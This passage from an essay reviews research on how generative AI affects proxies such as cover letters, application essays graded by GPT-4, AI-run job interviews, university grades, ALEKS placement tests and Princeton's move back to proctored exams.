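Here a is the writer's effort, e is their expertise and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 otherwise, and g is how much AI improves that writer's pitch. The evaluator wants to know e but sees only s.

An equal improvement for everyone would do no harm, so accuracy depends on who gains more. The model measures this with the covariance between e and g, which is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps novices more. Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model by setting the variance of both expertise and luck to 1 and the variance of the AI improvement to 2. The average squared error is then 0.5 without AI. With AI, it rises to 0.75 if the improvement is unrelated to expertise, but falls to 0.33 if the covariance is 1. AI leaves the error unchanged at a covariance of about 0.62. AI can therefore make applications more informative, but only if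 it helps experts a good deal more than novices.

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 343 writers and 801 evaluators, all recruited online. In the hiring experiment, people with experience in either data science or management consulting wrote cover letters for jobs in both fields. In the start-up experiment, entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education wrote business pitches for both. All the writers worked first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators who had hired or invested in the field each read eight pitches and estimated the probability that the writer of each one had experience in that field. They knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT.

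Evaluators rated the pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, but those pitches were also more alike. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. The size of the effect depends on the measure. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Evaluators mainly became less confident. Without ChatGPT, they were confident and right about 22% of pitches, and confident and wrong about 17%. With ChatGPT, these figures fell to 19% and 16%.

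The results were different for writers from countries where English is not the main language. ChatGPT helped experts in this group more than novices, perhaps because the experts knew the terms of their field and could give better instructions. Among writers from English-speaking countries, it helped novices more. Evaluators' errors about the writers from non-English-speaking countries seemed to fall on one measure and hardly changed on the other.

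Perhaps the most important result for the claim about proxies is that the evaluators did poorly even without AI. Their average squared error was 0.30. Half the writers were experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given a lower error of 0.25. Across both conditions, evaluators put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the novices'. The evaluators were online participants with little at stake, and an employer choosing a colleague might read more carefully. But the experiment gives little reason to think AI had much good judgement to undermine.

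### GPT-4 as a grader of application essays

A charity in Ghana gave AI a larger role in hiring for real jobs. It recruits graduates to teach for two years in poor rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, and staff or former teachers grade each answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Anyone with at least 18 points can attend an assessment day, which includes a mock lesson, a group activity, a problem-solving exercise and an interview. The charity used to see the essays as a sign of motivation because they took effort to write. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes an experiment run there in spring 2023. By then, detection software flagged about 60% of applicants as having used an LLM for at least one answer.

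Awuah and colleagues randomly divided 697 applications into three groups. Only human grades counted in the first group, and only grades from OpenAI's GPT-4 counted in the second. In the third, human graders gave a grade, saw GPT-4's and could then revise their own. Assessors at the assessment day did not know which group an applicant had been in.

| Share of all applicants who | People alone | GPT-4 alone | People shown GPT-4's grades |
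|---|---|---|---|
| were invited | 59% | 93% | 66% |
| attended the assessment day | 28% | 48% | 33% |
| received an offer | 21% | 39% | 25% |
| accepted it | 15% | 26% | 17% |

After adjusting for small differences between the groups, Awuah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 raised the share of applicants hired by 10.9 percentage points. Part of this gain came from GPT-4 grading generously and letting almost everyone through to interview. Extra interviews can be expensive, but the charity leaves posts empty if it can't find enough good candidates. The extra people GPT-4 invited were not noticeably weaker. About 81% of those who attended in the GPT-4 group received an offer, compared with 73% in the group graded by people. The old cut-off had probably excluded many applicants who could have passed.

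GPT-4 also ranked applicants better than people did. Among roughly the top 30 in each group, 31% of those ranked by people received an offer, and the share was 25 points higher for those ranked by GPT-4. These groups are small, but GPT-4's grades also predicted performance at the assessment day better than the human grades did. One likely reason is that GPT-4 graded more consistently. Two people grading the same answer agreed only 44% of the time, whereas GPT-4 repeated its own grade nearly 80% of the time.

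Human graders gained almost nothing from seeing GPT-4's grades. When they disagreed with GPT-4, their final grade still differed from its grade 81% of the time. This was especially likely for answers written by an LLM, which graders learnt to recognise and mark down, although the criteria did not mention AI. The charity seems to have lost good teachers because of this suspicion. When it went by GPT-4's grades, applicants whose essays came entirely from an LLM were at least as likely as the others to get an offer. When people made the final decision after seeing GPT-4's grades, applicants who had not relied entirely on an LLM were 80% more likely to get an offer than those who had.

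The experiment has no comparable results from before ChatGPT, so it does not show whether the essays used to be more informative. It also stops at hiring, so it does not show who went on to teach well. The essays had not become useless, even though applicants wrote them unsupervised and often with AI. The assessment day must have limited the damage from any bad grades, since applicants had to teach in front of someone before they could get a job.

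The written criteria and fixed cut-off also made it easy to replace the graders with GPT-4, since nothing else in the process had to change. This supports the idea that institutions that rely on proxies are the easiest to automate, although in this case automation improved the decisions.

### Does more structure make interviews better?

For decades, psychologists have compared looser and stricter ways of assessing job applicants. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same or similar questions, and the interviewer scores the answers by a common standard. The structured interview is closer to a proxy because it leaves the interviewer less room to depart from the measure. Researchers judge each method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later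 job performance.

Structured interviews are more reliable and more valid than unstructured ones. *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates' Job Outcomes* describes this as one of the most consistent findings in the field. Sackett and colleagues (2022) reanalysed earlier summaries of the evidence and ranked structured interviews above every other selection method they considered. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, add that these interviews disadvantage racial minorities less than some other strong predictors, including work samples and tests of general mental ability.

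The same reanalysis found that many of these methods predict performance less well than psychologists had believed. Employers see the performance only of people they hired, who mostly had high scores, so the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it is. Researchers therefore correct their estimates upwards, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier studies had applied this correction wrongly. For many methods, the revised average correlation between scores and performance was lower by 0.10 to 0.20. This is a large change, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation in performance and a correlation of 0.35 for only 12%. Even a good interview leaves most of the differences in performance between future employees unexplained.

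AI may help by making interviews more consistent. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large firms. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The recruiters and the AI followed the same guide, which listed the topics to cover but allowed follow-up questions. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter then made every hiring decision.

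Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those a recruiter interviewed. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, mostly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay for at least a month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the productivity of new employees did not fall, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to worse workers.

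Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, based on transcripts, AI interviews covered slightly more of the required topics than human interviews did. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human interviews. About 60% of recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality. Applicants reported gender discrimination less often with AI interviews (3.3%) than with human ones (6.0%). But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems.

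Some of the benefit may have come from having a fresh assessor or from using the language test more. Recruiters scored the interviews they had conducted themselves, but they took no part in the AI interviews they reviewed. They gave the AI interviews higher scores, but relied less on them and more on the test when deciding on offers. Either way, giving recruiters less control over the conversation did not make hiring worse. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment company after the study ended, although the company had no part in the analysis.

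These results challenge an assumption behind the claim that institutions that run on proxies are the most brittle to AI, which is that the judgement they have lost was valuable. In hiring, judgement without much structure was often inaccurate and inconsistent, so replacing some of it with a good measure could leave an institution better off. The measures that worked here still depended on people who could assess answers or watch applicants perform. They were also mostly used for junior jobs with many applicants, and Chicago Booth quotes Jabarian's advice that voice AI is best suited to such roles. A company choosing a chief executive may have more to lose by following a script.

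### Hiring in 2026

Much of the information about current practice comes from companies that sell recruitment software. Greenhouse's *Transforming hiring with Voice AI interviews* reports that applications per job have risen by 111%. The figure comes from the company's own data and helps it sell AI interviews, but it is close to the doubling on Freelancer.com. In Greenhouse's product, the employer chooses the questions and scoring criteria, and the AI conducts and scores the first interview. Greenhouse's *Why Voice AI is the most transformative technology to hit hiring* stresses that a person still decides who advances. But that person may see only scores and a written explanation, which would still give the AI's supplier considerable influence over the choice.

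Some employers use AI interviews to check the skills that applicants list. In an independent trial with applicants for software jobs, *Better Together* (2025) found that about 21% of those who completed an AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them as having no proficiency. An independent expert scored 60 of the recordings to check the AI's ratings. The study did not follow applicants into their jobs, so it doesn't show how much the missing skills mattered.

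Many employers also use one-way interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. Avery and colleagues tested these in 2024 with more than 3,000 applicants for programming, web design and content jobs in the United States. Compared with having no interview, a recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 53%, and a live online interview reduced it by 20%. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out too, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. In a separate survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition. Employers that add this step to handle a large number of applications may therefore lose some of the people they most want.

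Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the recorded interviews. The AI's scores predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' did. Recruiters tended to let the first answer influence their scores for the rest, and their scoring changed over the working day. However, these outcomes measure success in the job market rather than performance in a particular job. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so it may have predicted success partly because other employers were choosing people in the same way.

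Employers could also hold more interviews with people. The evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' study seemed to want more than written text to judge by. They were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT, and in a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often chose interviews as the alternative to written text. Interviews take staff time even when AI conducts them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one they had conducted themselves. Employers also learn less from an online interview if the applicant can consult a chatbot during it, so those who want to know what someone can do alone may still have to meet them in person.

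## Course grades at three universities since ChatGPT

Employers who learn little from written applications can look at university grades instead. According to To Vima, 37% of employers used grade averages in hiring in 2023, and the share has risen since, as companies look for consistent ways to screen huge numbers of entry-level applicants. But students can now have a chatbot do much of the work that goes into a grade. Three groups of researchers have used university records to study how much this has changed grades, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

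### What a grade stands for

A grade is a proxy for what a student has learnt in a course. Instructors usually calculate it from several pieces of work, such as essays, problem sets and exams, using weights given in the syllabus. Students use grades to decide what to study next, and graduate schools and employers use them to choose between applicants. A transcript does not show which grades came from supervised work.

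Grades were becoming less informative long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, for example, the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to about 60% in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026). The paper also cites Denning and colleagues, who found that changes in students' preparation could not explain rising grades at nine large public universities. One likely cause is that generous markers get better evaluations from students, which can help their careers. Another is that universities compete for students and for good jobs for their graduates.

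An A is usually the top grade, so as more students get one, it becomes harder for employers to tell the best students from the good ones. The older causes of grade inflation affect how instructors mark work or how universities report grades, but AI can change the work itself before the instructor sees it.

### How the studies identified exposed courses

All three studies use difference-in-differences to compare courses that are more and less exposed to AI. If average grades rise by 0.20 points in courses with many take-home essays and by 0.15 points in courses that rely on exams, the estimated effect of AI is the 0.05-point difference. This assumes that grades in both kinds of course would have changed by the same amount without AI. The method cannot detect an effect that is equally large in both.

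Chirikov studied 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a selective public university in Texas. He used an LLM to list the required tasks in each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A course's exposure is the share of these tasks that involve writing or coding. A course with one such task out of four would score 0.25, close to the average of 0.24.

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) studies about 37,000 students at an Israeli university. It counts a course as exposed if at least 40% of the grade came from presentations or work done at home, and as unexposed if no more than 10% did. The main comparison leaves out the courses in between.

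*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 138,386 students at a large public university in the American Midwest. The researchers, who work at the University of Michigan, used syllabi to measure the share of the final grade that came from work students did out of the instructor's sight, such as homework, papers and take-home exams. The syllabi were from 2019, before the pandemic or ChatGPT could affect them.

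The Michigan measure comes closest to measuring unsupervised work, but it is too broad. It counts marks for attendance, participation and quizzes as exposed to AI, although students earn many of them in class. A seminar that gives 30% of the grade for attendance and participation would therefore look partly exposed. Errors like this tend to make a real effect look smaller. The collection of syllabi also leaves out some large programmes, including computer science and business administration. In the Texas study, business, mathematics and computer science make up about a third of the courses.

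### What happened to grades

| | Texas | Israel | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018–2025, autumn only | 2018–2024 | 2016–2025 |
| What makes a course exposed | Writing and coding tasks | Work done at home, presentations | Unsupervised work |
| Change in the average grade | Up 0.12 on a 4-point scale | Up 0.6 to 1.3 on a 100-point scale | Up 0.01 to 0.07 on a 4-point scale |
| Other main result | A grades up 13 percentage points | Largest gains among lower grades | No clear change in failures or withdrawals |
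| Main weakness | Counts tasks, not their weight in the grade | Courses can change groups from year to year | Hard to separate AI from the pandemic |

In Texas, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a fully exposed course than in an unexposed one. That is about 30% of the 2022 average of 44%. The additional A's mainly replaced A-minuses and B-pluses, and the shares of C's, D's and F's did not clearly change.

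The increase depended on how much homework counted toward the grade. Where it counted for no more than 30%, exposure made no detectable difference to the share of A's. Where it counted for more, the effect of full exposure was 16 points larger. Chirikov concludes that students were using AI to do their work, since real learning should also have raised grades in courses that relied on exams. This is persuasive, although courses with more homework also give students more opportunity to learn with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI could raise scores on a test taken without it.

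Chirikov also checked whether grades rose in courses with more oral presentations, where AI is less useful. There was no clear rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as 13 points. The homework result is therefore much stronger evidence than this one that students were using AI in place of their own effort.

A large increase in submissions probably did not cause the rise in A's, because enrolment in exposed courses in Texas did not change detectably compared with other courses.

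In Israel, lower grades rose the most. In the first year after ChatGPT, the grade at the 25th percentile, which three-quarters of students exceed, rose by 3.0 points in exposed courses compared with unexposed ones. The median rose by 1.3 points, and the grade at the 75th percentile did not clearly change. Failures fell by about 30%. Grades therefore moved closer together, which makes it harder for employers to tell students apart.

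Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no such pattern. Their results were similar for students with strong and weak earlier records, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. They found no robust effect on average grades and could rule out an increase of more than 0.11 points in a fully exposed course (a B and a B-plus are 0.3 points apart).

### Why the headlines differ more than the results

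The 13-point increase in Texas is the estimated difference between a course with no writing or coding tasks and a course with only such tasks. At the average exposure of 0.24, the same estimate implies an increase of about 3 points. The share of A's at the university, averaged across courses, rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025 from all causes combined.

The paper's estimates suggest that most students whose grades rose moved up from an A-minus or a B-plus, though some may have moved up from a C. News coverage made the change sound larger. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* quoted Chirikov as saying, "We have a C student who is now an A student," and reported that top grades had risen by 30% in classes where AI is useful.

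A large change in the share of A's can mean only a small change in the average grade. If 13 students in a class of 100 move from an A-minus (3.67) to an A (4.0), the share of A's rises by 13 points but the average rises by only about 0.04. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues converted all three studies to a 4-point scale. Relative to less exposed courses, average grades in more exposed courses rose by 0.03 points in Texas and by 0.04 to 0.10 in Israel, depending on the method used to convert the Israeli marks. The Michigan estimates ranged from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.05. Most of the differences between the studies could be due to chance.

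The pandemic accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. In 2020 and 2021, many courses moved online, relied more on unsupervised work and probably marked more leniently. They were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore calculated

effect of AI = G − λ × P

where G is the change in grades in fully exposed courses compared with unexposed ones, from before the pandemic to after ChatGPT. P is the same comparison for the pandemic years, and λ is the share of the pandemic's effect that would have remained without AI. They estimated G at 0.01 and P at −0.06. If the pandemic's effect had disappeared by 2023, λ would be 0 and AI would have raised grades by 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. If all of it had remained, λ would be 1 and the effect would be 0.07 points, which is unlikely to be chance. If half had remained, the effect would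 be 0.04.

The same uncertainty affects the share of A's. At Michigan, AI raised it by 10.7 points (close to the Texas result) if the pandemic's effect had disappeared, but by only 3 points if that effect had lasted. A's had also been rising faster in exposed courses since 2016, so some of the increase may come from an older trend. Chirikov found no sign of such a trend in Texas, and leaving out autumn 2020 barely changed the Texas result. But such trends can be hard to detect. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculate that their tests would have a 50% chance of missing a steady difference in trend large enough to create a false effect of 0.12 points in their data.

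The studies also differ in whether they compare each course with its own past. Chirikov does this with course fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between courses, and so do Zumel Dumlao and colleagues. The main Israeli analysis instead compares each student's grades across courses. Exposed courses had an average grade of 90, compared with 84 for the others, and a course could move between the groups when its assessment changed. If a generously marked course joined the exposed group, the group's average could rise without anyone marking differently.

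Hausman and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each exposed course with a similar unexposed one. The estimated increase was then 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year and indistinguishable from zero in the second. It also became smaller and less certain when they kept each course's level of exposure fixed. There was probably some increase in Israel, but its size is uncertain.

Even the largest of these effects is small compared with ordinary grade inflation. At Michigan, grades within the same courses were 0.14 points higher after ChatGPT than before the pandemic, and they had already been rising by about 0.03 points a year. A course with average exposure to AI would have gained at most 0.06 points from it.

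### Did instructors return to supervised work?

Grades may have changed little because instructors made it harder to use AI. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues used syllabi to trace how much of a typical student's grade came from unsupervised work. Before the pandemic, that share was half or less. It rose to nearly 100% in the 2020–21 academic year, fell to about 60% by the time ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed between 50% and 63%.

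Instructors had therefore been moving back to supervised assessment since before ChatGPT, mostly as courses recovered from the pandemic. This left students with fewer opportunities to use AI than they would have had under the assessments used in 2021, even if few instructors had AI in mind. But until at least early 2025, unsupervised work still counted for more than it had before the pandemic. Nearly three-quarters of the classes taught in 2025 were in the same third of the exposure scale as in 2019, and the rest tended to rely more on unsupervised work than they had in 2019.

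Syllabus weights do not show whether an instructor has set harder essay questions or asked students to explain their homework in class. In a survey of 81 instructors at the Israeli university, 38% said they had changed nothing in response to AI, and 37% said they had made coursework harder to do with AI. Instructors could report more than one change, and 30% said they had increased in-class work. However, the university's records up to 2024 show no increase.

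*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (Potasznik and Haehn, 2026) surveyed instructors at the University of Massachusetts, Boston. Of the 15 who answered the question, 13 had changed their courses because of AI. Average grades rose by 0.25 points in the courses of the two who had not, and by 0.01 points in the others. We would expect this difference if redesigning courses had kept grades down, but two instructors are far too few for a firm conclusion.

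By 2025, 63% of the courses in the Texas study also had an AI policy in their syllabus. A policy may discourage some students from using AI, but it doesn't let an instructor see who wrote an essay.

### Do grades still put students in the right order?

Stable grades do not necessarily measure learning well. Some instructors grade to a curve, deciding in advance roughly how many students will get each grade. Suppose the best three essays in a class of ten always get an A. If three weaker students use a chatbot and overtake the strongest writers, the number of A's and the average grade stay the same, but the A's go to the weaker students.

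The Israeli results suggest that curves can hide an effect of AI. In courses without standardized grading, exposure raised grades by 1.2 points in the first year and 1.6 in the second, while grades in courses with it showed no clear change. The Michigan records do not include which instructors used a curve. Average grades there kept rising, so the university as a whole was not keeping to a fixed distribution, but individual instructors may have been.

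Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore looked for changes in who got the high grades by comparing students' grades with their scores on the SAT or ACT, the supervised tests that many American students take before university. Before the pandemic, a student who had scored 100 points higher on the SAT than a classmate got a grade about 0.21 points higher on average. If AI were lifting weaker students above stronger ones, this link should have weakened more in courses with more unsupervised work.

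The link did not detectably weaken. The estimated decline in fully exposed courses, compared with unexposed ones, was 0.007 or 0.016 points, depending on the assumption about the pandemic. The data rule out a decline of more than 0.035 points, or about a sixth of the original link. This is important evidence against the idea that grades have lost their meaning, because a curve that kept the average stable would not also keep the students in the same order.

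Scores became worse predictors of grades in all kinds of course, and the method could not detect an effect of AI that was equally large in all of them. The university had also stopped requiring scores from students entering from 2021 onward, so the later data leave out some weaker students. The result was similar for students who entered earlier, but most of them were in the later years of their degrees by the time ChatGPT appeared.

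More importantly, an SAT score reflects what a student could do before starting the course. Strong students may still get higher grades than weak ones even if all of them use AI and learn little. An employer could then infer something about a student's general ability from the grade, but not whether the student had learnt any chemistry. At Michigan, students' ratings of how much a course had improved their understanding did not clearly change, which is somewhat reassuring, but students may not notice what they have failed to learn.

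The Israeli study found more signs of disruption. Hausman and colleagues compared each student's rank in courses assessed mainly at home with their rank in courses assessed mainly in class, and the two differed more often after ChatGPT. This comparison is more direct than the one with SAT scores, because both ranks come from university work. However, grades in the exposed courses had also moved closer together, and when many students have nearly the same mark, one point can change a student's rank a lot.

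### How far grades have been hollowed out

On this evidence, AI has made grades only slightly less informative across a whole university. The effect is probably larger in courses with a lot of writing where homework counts for much of the grade. An A from such a course may now be much weaker evidence of what a student can do alone. Students just below an A seem to have gained most in Texas, and those with low marks gained most in Israel. Students who still do all their own work lose some of their advantage, and employers cannot tell from a transcript which A's to discount.

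Grades have held up better than cover letters on Freelancer.com, where tailoring stopped predicting good work. A system that grades unsupervised work should have been among the first to fail, whether the weakness is the proxy or the lack of supervision. One likely reason grades held up better is that they usually combine several kinds of work. At Michigan, nearly half of the average student's grade came from supervised work, which AI could not do for them. The Texas results also suggest that supervision matters, because A's did not clearly rise in exposed courses where homework counted for little, even though grades were proxies in those courses too.

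The outcome could still get worse. The Israeli grades end in 2024 and the others in autumn 2025, so none reflect the more capable models released since. Universities may also be slow to notice a decline, because they seldom learn whether a student who earned an A can use the material a year later. None of the three studies compared course grades with a later supervised test of the same material, which would show more directly whether the grades still reflect what students learned.

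## Supervised exams: ALEKS placement tests, Princeton and college admissions

Supervised exams are the hardest case for the claim that proxies make institutions brittle. An exam score is about as pure a proxy as any institution uses, and a computer can often calculate it without human judgement. If the claim is right, these scores should be becoming less informative, much as cover letters did, even when somebody watches the students.

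The placement test from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme, allows a direct comparison between supervised and unsupervised versions of the same proxy. More than four million students use ALEKS each year, and over 400 American colleges use the test to decide whether new students can start a mathematics course that counts towards their degree. Some students take it at a campus centre with a proctor (exam supervisor), and others take it elsewhere unsupervised.

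### Less time on word problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem in ALEKS. Word problems are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy the answer. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is harder to give to a chatbot. A change that affects all mathematics learning, such as a weaker year group, should affect both kinds.

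They first looked at how long students spent on problems while studying, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. Their model is

log(time) = topic + quarter + β × W × t

The topic term allows for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter term allows for changes that affect every topic in a given quarter. W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and t is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. For college students, β was −0.0284, so time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter compared with graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters.

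The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about ten and have less freedom to use AI. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall does not continue an earlier trend.

### The same test with and without a proctor

Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test to check whether students also got faster when a proctor was present. Without a proctor, the time students took to answer word problems fell by 11.6% compared with graph problems. With a proctor, it did not change, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 3%. If students had simply found a better way to work, they should have been faster with a proctor too.

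Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students got the answers right. ALEKS normally chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers, which makes results hard to compare, but it picks about one question in 30 at random. The researchers used only these random questions, from tests that students took after having a chance to practise in ALEKS.

| Change in word problems compared with graph problems, over eleven quarters | Without a proctor | With a proctor |
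|---|---|---|
| Time spent studying (college students) | −26.9% | Not measured |
| Time taken to answer in the placement test | −11.6% | No change |
| Odds of a correct answer in the placement test | +85% | −25% |

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose students used to get 60% of word problems right, or odds of 1.5. A 25% fall in the odds would reduce the share of correct answers to about 53%, while an 85% rise would increase it to about 74%. A college that relied on unproctored tests would think its new students were much better at word problems than earlier ones, when they were probably worse.

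The results on correct answers are much less certain than those on time. They rest on 6,698 answers with a proctor and 3,223 without. The fall in the odds with a proctor could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. When Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, an effect this large appeared by chance in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty.

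Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts opposite results with and without a proctor. But chatbots could have raised the unproctored results while something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, made students worse at word problems in particular. The study did not measure AI use and could not link individual students' practice to their tests. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

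Experiments make it more plausible that AI harmed learning. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026), a review of research and university policies, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 school students in Türkiye. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but about 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Another group, who used a version designed to act as a tutor, improved even more in practice and did not do worse on the exam. The effect seems to depend on how students use AI, which may be why Contractor and Reyes found that AI could help.

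The ALEKS results count heavily against the idea that relying on proxies is in itself what makes institutions vulnerable to AI. A placement score is a proxy with or without a proctor, but AI seems to have distorted only the unproctored scores. Supervision could not stop students from learning less, but it let colleges see that they had. The study did not examine whether proctored scores still predict how well students do in their mathematics courses, which would be a more direct test.

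ALEKS also uses students' answers to select what to teach them next. If a student pastes in answers from a chatbot, the programme may mark the topic as mastered and move on to a harder one. For students who rely on chatbots, this unproctored part of ALEKS may already have lost much of its teaching value, because it keeps assigning lessons that no longer match what they know.

### A Norwegian course that replaced its take-home exam

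Brattli, Utne and Lynch (2026), in *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI*, analysed the grades of 1,066 students in a compulsory course on organisational theory and leadership at a business school in Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students wrote the exam at home and could use any resources. In 2025, they wrote it in a supervised room without books or the internet. The rest of the course changed little, and the main examiner, grading criteria and type of question stayed the same.

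Between 2% and 6% of students failed in each of the take-home years, but 18.4% failed in 2025. Fewer students got a B or a C, while the share with an A hardly changed. Brattli and colleagues suggest that AI had mainly been helping students near the pass mark, since the strongest students could do well without it. The examiners knew that answers written in an exam room would be less polished and tried not to mark students down for this.

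However, failures were already rare in 2021 and 2022, when students had little or no access to tools like ChatGPT. The failure rate rose slightly until 2023 and then fell in 2024. If AI were the main reason so few students failed, the rate should have fallen clearly once students had access to it. A closed-book exam is also harder because students have less time, cannot look anything up and may be more nervous. Brattli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects from the loss of AI. It would help to know whether failures also rose in 2025 in similar courses that had always used closed-book exams.

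The course is still useful for comparing judgement with supervision, because examiners judged each answer in both kinds of exam. They could not have told who wrote a take-home answer by reading it carefully. Brattli and colleagues cite an experiment in which markers could not reliably distinguish students' own work from text that AI had written or modified.

Detection software is not accurate enough to replace supervision. Ansari cites a test of 14 detectors, none of which reached 80% accuracy, and another study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers. Of the 23 policy documents in Ansari's sample that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them and only one requires them.

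### Princeton and Stanford bring back proctors

Students at Princeton University had taken in-class exams without proctors since 1893. Under the Honor Code, they signed a pledge that they had not cheated and were required to report anyone who did. A university committee still supported this arrangement in 2019 (Princeton University, 2019).

In *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, Jarrett and Gordin (2026) explained to Princeton's faculty why unproctored exams were no longer working. Students could consult AI on a small device, which made cheating easier and harder for others to notice. Many who did notice were afraid to report it openly because other students might shame them on social media. Princeton had also moved many take-home exams into the classroom since the pandemic, and especially since late 2022. This was a reasonable response to AI, but it made grades depend more on exams that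 only other students were watching.

Surveys of seniors suggest that Princeton's old system of unsupervised exams had serious gaps. In 2025, 44.6% knew of violations they had chosen not to report, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. About 30% admitted to cheating, according to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*.

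On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to have instructors supervise all in-class exams from 1 July. Bonette (2026) reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that only one person voted against the change. In a survey of 806 students, 50.1% supported proctors and 44.9% opposed them.

Princeton's faculty had to change only one main line in its rules. Students still sign the pledge, and a student committee still decides whether somebody cheated. Proctors observe the exam and can act as witnesses, but they do not interfere with students. Princeton kept the exam score as its proxy but no longer relies on trust alone to protect it.

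The proposal relied on a widespread perception of cheating, not on a measurement of how much less accurate the scores had become. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) reports that AI-related cases have increased, though part of the increase could come from students and staff looking harder for them. The problem predates AI. AACRAO, an association of American university registrars and admissions officers, notes that Middlebury College's economics department brought in proctors in 2014.

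Princeton's decision also shows how an institution with slow feedback can correct itself. Students in an exam room can see classmates cheating, and they have a reason to object because a classmate who cheats may get a better grade than they do. AACRAO reports that both students and faculty pushed for the change. Even so, proctors did not return until more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

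Stanford University has made a more limited change. From 1 September 2026, instructors across the university may supervise in-person exams but do not have to, according to *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring*. The university recommends that all sections of a course follow the same approach. Otherwise, two students in the same course could get the same grade, one with a proctor and one without.

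### Admissions essays and admissions tests

College admissions offer a similar test of the claim. Applicants write essays unsupervised, and admissions staff can use their judgement to assess them, whereas applicants take the SAT and ACT under supervision and receive a score. If relying on proxies is what makes institutions brittle to AI, colleges should now trust the essays more than the tests.

The University of California (UC), which includes Berkeley and UCLA, suspended its test requirement during the pandemic and later stopped considering scores. In May 2026, more than 600 faculty members asked UC to require an SAT or ACT mathematics score from applicants in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), starting with the 2027–28 admissions cycle (Mouchawar, 2026, in UCLA's student newspaper). They argued that grades and essays could no longer show who was ready for these subjects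 because of "severe grade inflation and AI-assisted application essays" (quoted in The New American's *University of California STEM Faculty Demand Return to Using SAT Scores*).

The STEM letter later gained more than 2,300 signatures, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Faculty in other subjects wrote a second letter to ask for the tests' verbal section as well, and the two letters together have more than 3,000 signatures.

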